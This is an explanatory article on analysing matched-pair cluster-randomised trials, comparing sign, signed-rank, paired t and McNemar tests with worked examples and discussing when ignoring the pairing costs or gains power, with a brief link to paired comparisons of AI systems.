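# Paired and Unpaired Analysis of Matched-Pair Cluster Trials, and What It Means for Reporting AI Evaluation Results

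## What is a matched-pair cluster trial, and what does a significance test assume about it?

In a matched-pair cluster trial, researchers pair similar groups of people, such as villages, clinics or schools, and give a treatment to one randomly chosen group in each pair. The other group is the control. Statisticians call each group a cluster, meaning a set of observations that receives the treatment together, or whose outcomes are correlated. Analysts can test the results in several standard ways, which sometimes lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

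In *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, Imai, King and Nall (2009) describe their matched-pair cluster trial of Seguro Popular, a health insurance programme for the roughly 50 million Mexicans who had no cover. They divided the country into 12,824 health clusters, each the area that one clinic or hospital serves. The government agreed to random assignment in more than 100 of them. The researchers paired these clusters on demographics, poverty, education and health infrastructure. In each pair, one cluster chosen at random received money for its clinics and a campaign to enrol families, while the other had to wait. The main outcome was households' out-of-pocket spending on health care.

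Cluster trials have become common. Arnold, Rerolle and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic pair matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials*, counted 12 in the medical index PubMed for 2000 and 465 for 2022. Pairing is less common. Imai, King and Nall, in their *Rejoinder* (2009) to critics, reviewed 106 published cluster experiments and found that 19% used matched pairs and almost 60% used no background information to assign the treatment.

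### Why researchers assign treatments to whole groups

Some treatments can only be given to a whole group. A hospital that changes its electronic records, for example, changes them for every patient. Other treatments could be assigned to individuals, but doing so would spoil the comparison. *Cluster‐randomized controlled trials* (Chaplin and Dwan, 2023) gives the example of dietary advice, which people in the control group may pick up from treated neighbours. Vaccinated people also protect those around them. Researchers want to measure this protection as well as the vaccine's direct effect, and only a comparison of whole communities captures both.

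*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) advises using group assignment only when necessary. When individuals are assigned instead, spillover between them predictably pulls the estimated effect towards zero, but making up for this often takes far fewer extra participants than clustering does.

The reason clustering demands more people is that members of a cluster resemble each other. Residents of one village share its water and its clinic, so a second resident adds less information than a resident of some other village would. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of the outcome's variance that lies between clusters and not within them. It runs from 0, where neighbours are no more alike than strangers, to 1, where everybody in a cluster has the same outcome. The design effect (DE)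 then gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

DE = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people in each cluster. *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization*, a guide from EGAP, a network of experimental social scientists, gives the example of a study of 200 people in 10 clusters of 20 with an ICC of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and 200 divided by 10.5 is about 19, so the study is about as precise as one with 19 unrelated people. Making it much more precise would require new clusters, because under this formula the effective number of people in the same ten clusters can never exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20, however many are recruited.

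An ICC of 0.5 is extreme. In the Bangladeshi trial that Arnold and colleagues reanalysed, the ICC for several growth and infection outcomes was between 0.05 and 0.07. Even at 0.05, clusters of 20 give a design effect of 1.95, which cuts the effective sample size almost in half, and the reduction is greater with larger clusters. EGAP simulated 10 villages of 100 people with an ICC of 0.1 and calculated the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the experiment. The true standard error was 0.26, but a formula that treated the villagers as unrelated gave 0.08, less than a third of that.

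### What the matching and the coin flip do

Most cluster trials have few clusters. Ivers, Halperin and colleagues (2012), in *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, cite a review of 300 trials in which the median was 21 clusters and a quarter of the trials had fewer than 12. With so few clusters, simple randomization can easily produce two arms that are unlike each other. In one school trial, more of the single-sex schools were assigned to one arm, and analyses with and without adjustment for pupils' sex gave opposite findings.

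Matching guards against this. Ivers and colleagues cite a trial of an intervention against sexually transmitted diseases in which researchers formed six pairs of communities. Paired communities had the same kind of location (roadside, lakeshore, island or rural) and similar records of clinic attendance for these diseases, and they were generally in the same district less than 50 km apart. A matched pair is two units chosen before the trial to be alike, one of which is then randomly assigned to receive the treatment.

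Within each pair, the assignment amounts to a fair coin flip, independent of the flips for other pairs. At the end of the trial, the analyst can subtract the control community's outcome from the treated community's outcome to get the pair difference. The subtraction removes the effect of whatever the two communities have in common, such as a bad malaria season along the same shore. They will also differ in ways nobody measured, but each had the same chance of being treated, so on average over all possible flips these differences favour neither arm.

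A poor match therefore wastes the effort of matching but does not bias the average pair difference. For example, several of Arnold's co-authors paired 22 communities in Bolivia by their initial rate of diarrhoea and found afterwards that it did not predict the later rate. Matching also means that if one community drops out, an analysis of pair differences loses its partner too, which is a substantial loss in a trial with six pairs.

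### P-values, intervals and the two kinds of error

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the treatment has no effect, and a test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from that hypothesis, such as the average pair difference. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability that the statistic would be at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Those assumptions include the null hypothesis, as well as others about how the researchers collected the data and whether they chose this analysis for its result. A small p-value indicates that the data fit the full set of assumptions poorly, but not which assumption is responsible.

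A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean there is a 3% chance that the treatment has no effect.

Researchers call a result significant when the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05. The type I error rate is how often a test reports an effect when there is none, and a valid test with a cut-off of 0.05 keeps this rate at or below 5%. Power is how often a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. A valid test can still have hardly any power, which is one reason a non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect.

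A 95% confidence interval gives more information. It contains every effect size that the same kind of test would not reject at the 0.05 level. If the researchers' assumptions hold, then in the long run 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect. An interval from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 9 includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes gains that a health ministry would welcome.

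### Two justifications for a test

All of these definitions refer to what would happen "by chance", and there are two accounts of where the chance comes from.

In the first, the units are a random sample from a larger population. Another sample would have given different results, and the test measures how much they could vary from sample to sample. The familiar two-group t-test makes this assumption, and its null hypothesis is that the two populations have the same mean. Vanhove (2025), in *The population model and the randomisation model of statistical inference*, calls random sampling a useful fiction, because most experiments recruit volunteers instead of drawing participants at random from a population. The Mexican trial has the same problem, because its clusters were those where politics allowed an experiment. Imai and colleagues accept that any estimate for the whole country depends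 on assumptions about how those clusters entered the study.

In the second account, each unit has two fixed potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. Only the assignment is random, and it determines which outcome the researchers see, so the account doesn't require a population. Ronald Fisher built the randomisation test on this idea in the 1930s. Its null hypothesis, called the sharp null, is that the treatment has no effect on any unit.

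Under the sharp null, the treatment affected nobody, so each community's unobserved outcome in the other arm is the same as its observed one. Reversing the coin flip in one pair would then turn a pair difference of +3 into −3 and change nothing else. Six pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 sets of flips, and the analyst can calculate the average pair difference for each. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one. If all six differences favour the treatment, only the actual assignment and its complete reversal are that extreme, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, so no result could reach significance at the 0.05 level. The calculation doesn't rely on a normal distribution or a large sample. However, the conclusion covers only the units in the trial, and as Vanhove points out, any extension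 to other places has to rest on knowledge of the subject.

Jerzy Neyman, like Fisher, relied only on the random assignment, but he tested a weaker hypothesis, the average null. Under this null, the effects on the units in the trial average out to zero, though some villages may gain and others lose. Ministries and doctors usually care about this average, and rejecting the sharp null does not show that it differs from zero.

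An invented example shows how differently a test can perform for the sharp null and the average null. In five of six pairs, the two villages are identical and the treatment raises the outcome by 1 point in each. In the sixth pair, one village scores 0 with or without the treatment, and the other scores 11 without it and 1 with it. Ten villages gain 1 point, one loses 10 and one is unaffected, so the average effect is zero. In half of all possible trials, the coin toss assigns the treatment to the village it harms. All six pair differences then equal +1, and the randomisation test gives a p-value of 0.031. Rejecting the sharp null is correct, since the treatment does affect villages. But the average null is true, and the test rejects it at the 5% level in half of all trials, a type I error rate of 50%.

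Statisticians have worked out some of the conditions under which a randomisation test is safe for both purposes. Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, note that some versions of the test fail for the average null even in very large trials. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, prove that in matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, the test based on the difference in means is valid for the average null at any sample size, and give a counterexample for outcomes that can take other values. A village's outcome is typically a rate or an average, so the proof does not cover most matched-pair cluster trials that analyse one number per cluster.

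Tests of the two nulls can also disagree in the other direction, rejecting the average null but not the sharp null. If the treatment affects nobody, its average effect must be zero, so evidence against the average null should also count against the sharp null. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, found that the usual procedures break this rule. In a simulated experiment on 100 units, 1,000 random assignments produced 15 cases in which Neyman's test rejected the average null while Fisher's test did not reject the sharp null, and none of the reverse. With arms of unequal size and unequal variances, the count rose to 62. The tests disagree because Fisher's estimates the noise as if the treatment had done nothing, so a real difference between the arms inflates the estimate. Ding showed that the same thing happens in matched pairs. The two results are logically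 consistent, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true, but a reader who sees only the results will find them contradictory.

Tests of the same null can also disagree. Vanhove reanalysed an experiment, without clusters or pairs, in which 114 people in Brasília guessed how many times a man had rolled some dice before they saw him. A randomisation test on the difference in average guesses gave a p-value of 0.17. The same test on the square roots of the guesses gave 0.048, and a version based on ranks gave 0.049. All three are valid tests of the same sharp null, provided the analyst chooses one before looking at the results.

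## How do the sign test, the signed-rank test and the paired t-test work?

All three tests start from one number per pair, the pair difference. The table below gives invented success rates, in per cent, for eight pairs of clinics.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 31 | 42 | 48 | 57 | 66 | 75 | 88 |
| Treated | 23 | 36 | 41 | 54 | 61 | 68 | 82 | 96 |
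| Difference | 3 | 5 | −1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The treated clinic did better in seven of the eight pairs, and the average difference is 34/8 = 4.25 percentage points. An unpaired test would compare this difference with the wide spread between clinics, and the result would be far from significant.

### The sign test

For the sign test, the analyst counts the positive differences, here seven out of eight. Under the sharp null, reversing the coin flip in a pair would only have changed the sign of its difference. Each sign is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely.

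One pattern has eight positive signs and eight patterns have seven, so nine patterns favour the treatment at least as much as the actual result. Another nine are at least as extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 18/256, or 0.070.

This calculation is exact for clusters because the coin flip assigned whole clinics and each clinic contributes a single rate. It remains exact however closely the patients within a clinic resemble each other.

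### The signed-rank test

The sign test would give 0.070 whichever pair had the negative difference. In this table the negative difference is also the smallest in magnitude, which the signed-rank test takes into account. Frank Wilcoxon, a chemist who wanted a quicker calculation than the t-test for his laboratory data, proposed the signed-rank test in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (1945), along with a separate rank test for unpaired measurements.

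The analyst ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The sizes in this table are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so each difference's rank equals its size. The only negative difference has rank 1, so the negative ranks sum to 1, while all eight ranks sum to 36.

Under the sharp null, the coin flips change the signs of the differences but not their sizes, so the ranks are fixed and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the 256 possible sign patterns, one gives a negative rank sum of 0 and one gives a sum of 1. Two more are equally extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/256, or 0.016.

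Listing every pattern becomes slow with many pairs, so software often uses a normal distribution with mean n(n + 1)/4 and variance n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24, where n is the number of pairs. For eight pairs, the mean is 18 and the variance is 51, and the approximate p-value is 0.017, already close to the exact one.

### The paired t-test

The paired t-test uses the actual sizes of the differences. Its statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

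t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. In the table, s is 2.92, so the standard error is 2.92/√8 = 1.03 and t is 4.25/1.03 = 4.12. The t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.004.

The usual justification for the paired t-test is that the differences are a random sample from a normal distribution. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives another, based only on the coin flips. In a large trial, the average of the randomly signed differences is approximately normal unless a few of them dominate it.

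The textbook also shows that the standard error works for testing the average null. Each pair has only one treated and one control unit, so the data cannot show how much the difference within a pair would vary from one coin flip to the next. The t-test uses the variation between pairs instead. On average, this overstates the variance of d̄ by Σ(τᵢ − τ)² / (n(n − 1)), where τᵢ is the average effect in pair i and τ is the average over all pairs. If the treatment has the same average effect in every pair, the excess is zero. Otherwise the standard error tends to be too large, which makes false positives less likely. But the argument that d̄ is approximately normal requires more pairs than the eight here.

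### Why three valid tests give three answers

The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.016, compared with 0.070 for the sign test, because it also uses the ranks of the differences. The sign test counts all 18 patterns of signs that are at least as lopsided as the observed one, while the signed-rank test counts only the four in which all the differences have the same sign or only the smallest has the opposite sign.

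The t-test's p-value is smaller than the signed-rank test's (0.004 against 0.016) entirely because the t-test uses a smooth t-distribution. Using the actual sizes of the differences has no effect in this table, because each size equals its rank, so a randomisation test on the average difference gives exactly the same p-value as the signed-rank test. The smallest p-value that randomisation test can give with eight pairs is 2/256, or 0.008, which it would give if all eight differences were positive.

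Vanhove writes that it is surprisingly hard to construct realistic examples in which a t-test and a randomisation test on the mean differ markedly. His example has two unpaired groups with 27 people in total. With eight pairs, the p-values from the two tests can differ by a factor of four, though mostly in the far tail. The t-test is significant at the 0.05 level in 14 of this table's 256 sign patterns, so its type I error rate under the sharp null is 5.5%. The rate is 3.9% for the signed-rank test and 0.8% for the sign test.

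A single extreme pair can have a much larger effect. Suppose the control clinic in the eighth pair had scored 48 instead of 88. That pair's difference rises from 8 to 48 and the average difference from 4.25 to 9.25, so the treatment looks better. But the standard error rises from 1.03 to 5.6, t falls to 1.65 and the t-test's p-value rises to 0.14. The p-values from the sign test and the signed-rank test don't change, because the eighth difference was already positive and the largest.

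The sign test can also give the smallest p-value of the three. Wilcoxon illustrated his test with Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, but the two exceptions were large, with ranks 10 and 14. If the data are treated as a randomised experiment, the p-values are:

| Test on Darwin's 15 pairs | Two-sided p-value |
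|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.007 |
| Signed-rank test | 0.041 |
| Paired t-test | 0.0497 |
| Randomisation test on the average difference | 0.053 |

The last figure is twice the one-sided p-value of 0.026 in *A First Course in Causal Inference*. The two exceptions count more against cross-fertilisation in tests that give more weight to the size of the differences. Running several of these tests and reporting the best result creates what Vanhove calls a multiple-comparisons problem, which can raise the type I error rate above 5%.

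### The smallest p-value a trial can reach

With n pairs, no two-sided test based on the coin flips can give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ, which explains the limits given earlier for five and six pairs. The table shows what a result in favour of the treatment needs to be significant at the 0.05 level.

| Pairs | Smallest two-sided p-value | Sign test: most negative differences allowed | Signed-rank test: largest negative rank sum allowed |
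|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | never significant | never significant |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1 | 8 |

With eight pairs, the sign test is significant only if all eight differences have the same sign. If each difference has a 90% chance of being positive, all eight are positive in only 0.9⁸ = 43% of trials.

A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, halves the minimum p-value to 1/2ⁿ, so five pairs are enough. Pairing also raises the minimum in very small trials. With eight clusters in four pairs, there are 16 possible assignments and the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.125. If the researchers instead choose any four of the eight clusters at random, there are 70 assignments and the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes the same comparison with one-sided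 tests, and notes that in such a small trial pairing has no advantage for a randomisation test even when the matching variables predict the outcome perfectly.

The book also analyses a real trial with eight pairs of school classes. One class in each pair watched *The Electric Company*, an educational television programme, during reading lessons. The average test score in these classes was 13.4 points higher than in their partner classes, with a standard error of 4.6. On the same differences, the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.023, the signed-rank test 0.039 and the sign test 0.29.

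In several pairs, however, the class that watched the programme had also scored higher on a test beforehand. Adjusting for this by regression reduces the estimated effect to 9.0 points and its standard error to 1.4. The p-value from the t-distribution falls to about 0.001, again below the minimum of 0.008 for eight pairs. The book recommends keeping the adjusted t-statistic but calculating its p-value from all 256 possible assignments.

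### Zeros and ties

Cluster trials often have pairs with a difference of exactly zero, or several pairs with differences of the same size. If each clinic has 20 patients, for example, success rates can only differ by multiples of 5 percentage points.

Under the sharp null, a pair with a difference of zero would have given zero whichever way the coin fell, so it gives no evidence about the direction of the effect. Wilcoxon's rule is to drop such pairs and rank the rest. John Pratt proposed a different rule in 1959, which is to rank the zeros along with the other differences and then drop them without ranking the rest again. The remaining differences therefore have higher ranks than they would under Wilcoxon's rule.

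The choice of rule can determine whether a result is significant at the 5% level. For example, suppose nine pairs have differences 0, 1, 2, 3, −4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Under Wilcoxon's rule, the negative difference has rank 4 out of 8, and 14 of the 256 possible sign patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.055. Under Pratt's rule, the ranks run from 2 to 9 and the negative difference has rank 5. Only 12 patterns are then at least as extreme, so the p-value is 0.047. Both calculations are exact, so a researcher should name the rule before seeing the data.

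For the sign test, analysts usually drop zeros as well. *The sign test for paired data*, a teaching text, also describes the option of counting them as minus signs, on the grounds that equal scores are not evidence of change. With seven positive differences and one zero, dropping the zero gives a p-value of 2/128, or 0.016, while counting it as a minus gives 0.070. Counting zeros as minuses is valid but conservative, and the test loses much of its power when there are many of them.

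Non-zero differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they would have occupied. If 2 and −2 would have occupied ranks 2 and 3, each gets 2.5. Printed tables for the signed-rank test are then no longer exact, but the analyst can still get an exact p-value by listing every pattern of signs with the shared ranks.

### Symmetry and the Hodges-Lehmann estimate

When analysts treat the differences as a sample from a population, the signed-rank test's null hypothesis is that their distribution is symmetric about zero. Randomisation within pairs guarantees this symmetry under the sharp null, but not if the treatment has effects that average to zero. For example, a treatment might slightly lower the success rate in most pairs and greatly raise it in a few. The average difference can then be zero, yet with enough pairs the signed-rank test will give a significant negative result. Without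 symmetry, a significant result is therefore not evidence about the mean or even the median.

A p-value also doesn't measure how large the effect is. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann developed an estimate of the effect to accompany the rank tests, which assumes that the treatment adds the same amount to every cluster's outcome. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) describes the test behind this estimate. To test whether the treatment adds exactly τ points, the analyst subtracts τ from each pair difference and applies the signed-rank test to the adjusted differences. If τ is correct, these are the differences the trial would have produced with no treatment effect, and their signs behave like fair coin flips.

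The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is the value of τ that balances the positive and negative rank sums. To find it, the analyst averages each difference with itself and with every other difference, then takes the median of these averages. The eight differences give 36 averages, ranging from −1 to 8, with a median of 4.5, compared with a mean difference of 4.25.

The matching confidence interval contains every τ that the signed-rank test does not reject. With eight pairs, a rank sum of 3 or less is significant, so the analyst leaves out the three smallest and three largest of the 36 averages. The rest run from 1.5 to 7, which is the confidence interval. Its exact confidence level is 96.1% rather than 95%, because only certain levels are possible with 256 patterns. The t-test gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.7. The sign test gives an interval of −1 to 8, which includes zero and has an actual confidence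 level of 99.2%.

An equal effect in every cluster is a strong assumption for success rates, because a clinic that already succeeds with 96% of its patients cannot gain another 7 points. If effects vary, the Hodges-Lehmann estimate still describes the centre of the observed differences, but the exact interval is no longer justified.

### Efficiency in large trials

Statisticians compare two tests by the ratio of the numbers of observations they need for the same power. The asymptotic relative efficiency is the limit of this ratio in large samples, for effects so small that even a large trial could miss them. A test with an efficiency of 0.5 relative to the t-test needs twice as many pairs as the t-test.

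If the differences have a symmetric density f centred on the true effect, with variance σ², the efficiencies relative to the t-test are:

- sign test: 4σ² f(0)², where f(0) is the height of the density at its centre
- signed-rank test: 12σ² (∫f²)²

For normally distributed differences, the efficiency relative to the t-test is 2/π, or about 0.64, for the sign test and 3/π, or about 0.95, for the signed-rank test. Where the t-test needs 100 pairs, the signed-rank test needs about 105 and the sign test about 157. Mood (1954), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, calculated the same two efficiencies for the corresponding tests on unpaired groups.

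The advantage reverses when extreme differences are common. For the double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the formulas imply that the t-test needs 1.5 times as many pairs as the signed-rank test and twice as many as the sign test.

In *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* (1956), Hodges and Lehmann proved that the efficiency of Wilcoxon's two-sample test relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864, whatever the shape of the distribution. They also proved the same bound for the signed-rank test when the distribution is symmetric, so at worst that test needs about 116 pairs where the t-test needs 100. The relative efficiency has no upper limit, as Hallin, Swan and Verdebout note in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* (2013).

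This is a good argument for using the signed-rank test by default, but it assumes that the treatment shifts the whole distribution by a constant amount. If the treatment has a large effect in a few clusters and none in the rest, the bound does not apply. The bound is also a large-sample result, so it does not capture the sign test's actual type I error rate of 0.8% with eight pairs, which causes much of the test's weakness at that size.

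### McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes

Sometimes each unit has only a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a clinic met its vaccination target. The difference within a pair is then +1, 0 or −1. It is 0 when both members succeeded or both failed. Pairs whose members differ are called discordant.

Applying the sign test to the discordant pairs gives the exact form of McNemar's test. The test counts the pairs in which only the treated unit succeeded (b) and the pairs in which only the control succeeded (c). Under the sharp null, b has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c fair coin flips. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a large-sample version in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). This version compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

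All non-zero differences now have the same size, so they share the same rank. The sign test, the signed-rank test and the randomisation test on the average difference therefore give identical exact p-values.

Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, uses an example with 1,000 pairs. Both members failed in 800 pairs and both succeeded in 100. Only the treated unit succeeded in 70, and only the control in 30. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 in 100 coin flips, which is about 0.00008. The other 900 pairs do not affect the p-value, but they do change the estimated effect. The treatment raised the success rate by (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. If the trial had included only the 100 pairs whose outcomes differed, the p-value would have been the same but the gain would have been 40 percentage points.

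The Hodges-Lehmann approach does not suit these outcomes. As Wilson points out, a treatment could add the same non-zero amount to every outcome only if all the units would have had the same outcome without it.

The exact McNemar test is equivalent to a randomisation test on the difference in means, so the proof by Sudijono and colleagues for the average null also applies to it. If success scores +½ and failure −½, a unit that the treatment helps scores +½ when treated and −½ when not, so it adds half a point to the treated-minus-control difference in either arm. A unit that the treatment harms subtracts half a point in either arm. These units add no randomness, but the test is calculated as if they did, so it overstates the noise and is conservative.

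The average null concerns all 2,000 units, and the evidence is weaker for a claim about the 1,000 treated units alone. The treatment might have caused 100 of their successes and prevented 100 other successes, for a net effect of zero. Wilson proves that one such pattern of effects is always the hardest to reject. In this example, its one-sided p-value is about 0.012, compared with 0.00004 under the sharp null.

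### When the differences are not independent

The exact tests need a separate coin flip for each difference. Suppose a trial has eight pairs of clinics, and researchers match 50 patients in each treated clinic with 50 in its partner clinic, which gives 400 differences. The trial still had only eight coin flips, and reversing one would change the signs of 50 differences. An ordinary sign test or signed-rank test on the 400 differences assumes 2⁴⁰⁰ equally likely patterns of signs, but eight flips can produce only 256.

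In the most extreme case, all 50 differences from one pair of clinics have the same sign. A sign test on all 400 differences would be significant unless the clinic pairs split four to four. Under the sharp null, this gives a type I error rate of 186/256, or 73%. With a more realistic intracluster correlation of 0.05 among the signs, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the error rate is still about 29%.

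Correlation between pairs does less harm when each pair is randomised separately. Even if several pairs of clinics lie in the same district and share an epidemic, the signs of their differences are independent under the sharp null, because the treatment assignments are independent. But if the treatment works better in some districts than in others, eight pairs from two districts give researchers less information about its effect in other districts than eight pairs from eight districts would.

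The simplest way to handle patients within clinics is to calculate one rate per clinic and one difference per pair, as in the table at the start of this section. A clustered signed-rank test instead keeps the individual differences. The analyst ranks all 400 by size, attaches the signs and adds up the signed ranks within each pair of clinics to get a total Sᵢ. Under the sharp null, each total was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The analyst can therefore list the 256 possible sign patterns of the eight totals or, with many pairs, compare ΣSᵢ / √(ΣSᵢ²) with a normal distribution. The smallest possible p-value is still 2/256, however many patients each clinic has.

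Not every clustered rank test fits this design. Newer (2025), in *Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data*, warns that the usual normal approximations for these tests can be inaccurate when there are few clusters, and develops a faster way to approximate the exact p-values. In simulations, this method controlled the type I error rate as well as full randomisation tests did. But it reshuffles treatment labels among members of the same cluster, which suits a trial that assigns patients individually within each clinic. In a matched-pair cluster trial, everyone in a clinic has the same label, so the only valid reshuffling swaps the labels of the two clinics in a pair.

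## What does ignoring the pairs cost, and when does it help?

Statisticians call an unpaired analysis of matched data "breaking the matches". When every cluster counts equally, breaking the matches changes the uncertainty but not the estimated effect, because the average pair difference equals the difference between the two arms' averages. For the eight pairs of clinics in the previous section, it raises the t-test's p-value from 0.004 to 0.72.

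### How correlation within pairs reduces the variance

Suppose that outcomes have variance s² in each arm, and that the outcomes of the two clusters in a pair have correlation r. The variance of a pair difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance:

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

The average of n independent pair differences therefore has variance 2s²(1 − r)/n. An unpaired test treats the arms as independent, which is equivalent to setting r to zero, so it uses 2s²/n. The unpaired variance is 1/(1 − r) times the paired variance. If r is 0.5, this factor is 2, and a trial without matching would need twice as many clusters for the same precision. The formula applies to any paired comparison, including one between two AI systems that answer the same questions.

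In the clinic table, success rates run from 20% to 96%, but clinics in the same pair never differ by more than 8 percentage points, and r is about 0.995. Matching in real trials is rarely this close. The variance is 516 for the control clinics and 592 for the treated ones. The unpaired standard error is √(516/8 + 592/8) = 11.8 points, compared with 1.03 in the paired analysis, so t is 4.25/11.8 = 0.36. The 95% confidence interval runs from −21 to 29 points, compared with 1.8 to 6.7 in the paired analysis.

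### The unpaired test is usually too cautious

When r is positive, the unpaired test overstates the noise. The formula gives the following error rates for an unpaired test at the 0.05 level in a large trial. The last column shows the unpaired test's power to detect an effect that a paired test would detect 80% of the time.

| Correlation within pairs | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 8.6% | 86% |
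| 0 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 0.65 | 0.1% | 30% |

Simulations in *Mistaken identities lead to missed opportunities* (2023) show the same pattern. With normally distributed data, a sample size of 75 and a correlation of 0.65, the unpaired t-test had a lower type I error rate than the other methods. For matched-pair cluster trials with clusters of different sizes, Bai, Shaikh and colleagues proved in *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) that a common regression test that accounts for the clusters but not the pairs is generally conservative in large samples.

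When r is positive, a significant result from an unpaired test is therefore still credible, but a non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect. At r = 0.5, the unpaired test has only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect that a paired test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

*Aspects of matching and power in group randomized trials* (Dunning, 2001) showed that when r is negative, the unpaired test understates the noise and produces too many false positives. r could be negative if neighbouring clinics compete for the same nurses, so that one clinic does well at its partner's expense. Imai and colleagues list correlations from seven published studies: 0.94, 0.63, 0.49, 0.41, 0.21, 0.13 and −0.32. The negative value may be due to chance, because a few pairs give a very rough estimate of r. With eight pairs and a true correlation of zero, 5% of trials would produce an estimate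 beyond ±0.71.

### What pairing costs in degrees of freedom

A t-test estimates the variance from the data. Its degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information behind that estimate, and the fewer there are, the larger t must be for a significant result. A paired test on n pairs has n − 1 degrees of freedom, while an unpaired test on the same data has 2n − 2. With four pairs, t must exceed 3.18 in the paired test and 2.45 in the unpaired one.

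The width of a confidence interval is proportional to this critical value times the standard error. Pairing therefore gives a narrower interval, on average, only if

r > 1 − (t₂ₙ₋₂ / tₙ₋₁)²

where each t is the critical value for the degrees of freedom in its subscript. The table shows this break-even correlation. Its last column uses a result that Arnold and colleagues cite: if researchers match perfectly on one baseline variable, r equals the square of that variable's correlation with the outcome.

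| Pairs | Break-even r | Correlation needed between matching variable and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Comparing the smallest effects that the two designs can detect with 80% power gives similar values. Imai and colleagues calculate a break-even correlation of 0.56 for three pairs, and Arnold and colleagues calculate 0.11 for ten pairs.

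*Correcting Two-Sample z and t Tests for Correlation* explores keeping the unpaired test's degrees of freedom by running that test and dividing t by √(1 − r) to correct for the correlation r. But if the two arms have equal sample variances and the analyst estimates r from the same data, the result is exactly the paired t-statistic, for which the correct critical value has n − 1 degrees of freedom. Using the critical value for 2n − 2 instead gives a type I error rate of about 9% with four pairs, 7% with eight and 5.5% with 30. The correction therefore does little harm in large trials, but the extra degrees of freedom also bring little benefit there.

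### When do simulations favour breaking the matches?

The debate began with trials of health campaigns, which often had only a few communities. Martin, Diehr and colleagues (1993), in *The effect of matching on the power of randomized community intervention studies*, warned that a small matched trial would probably have less power than an unmatched one. With ten or fewer pairs, they advised matching only if researchers were confident that the outcomes of paired communities had a correlation of at least 0.2, and they considered 0.25 difficult to achieve. Even with perfect matches, a correlation of 0.25 requires a matching variable correlated 0.5 with the outcome.

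Most of the same team then proposed a compromise in *Breaking the Matches in a Paired T-Test for Community Interventions* (Diehr, Martin and colleagues, 1993). Researchers could match communities to avoid an embarrassing imbalance, then ignore the pairs in the analysis. In the team's simulations, this increased power with fewer than ten pairs. An unmatched design had the most power if researchers didn't know which variables to match on.

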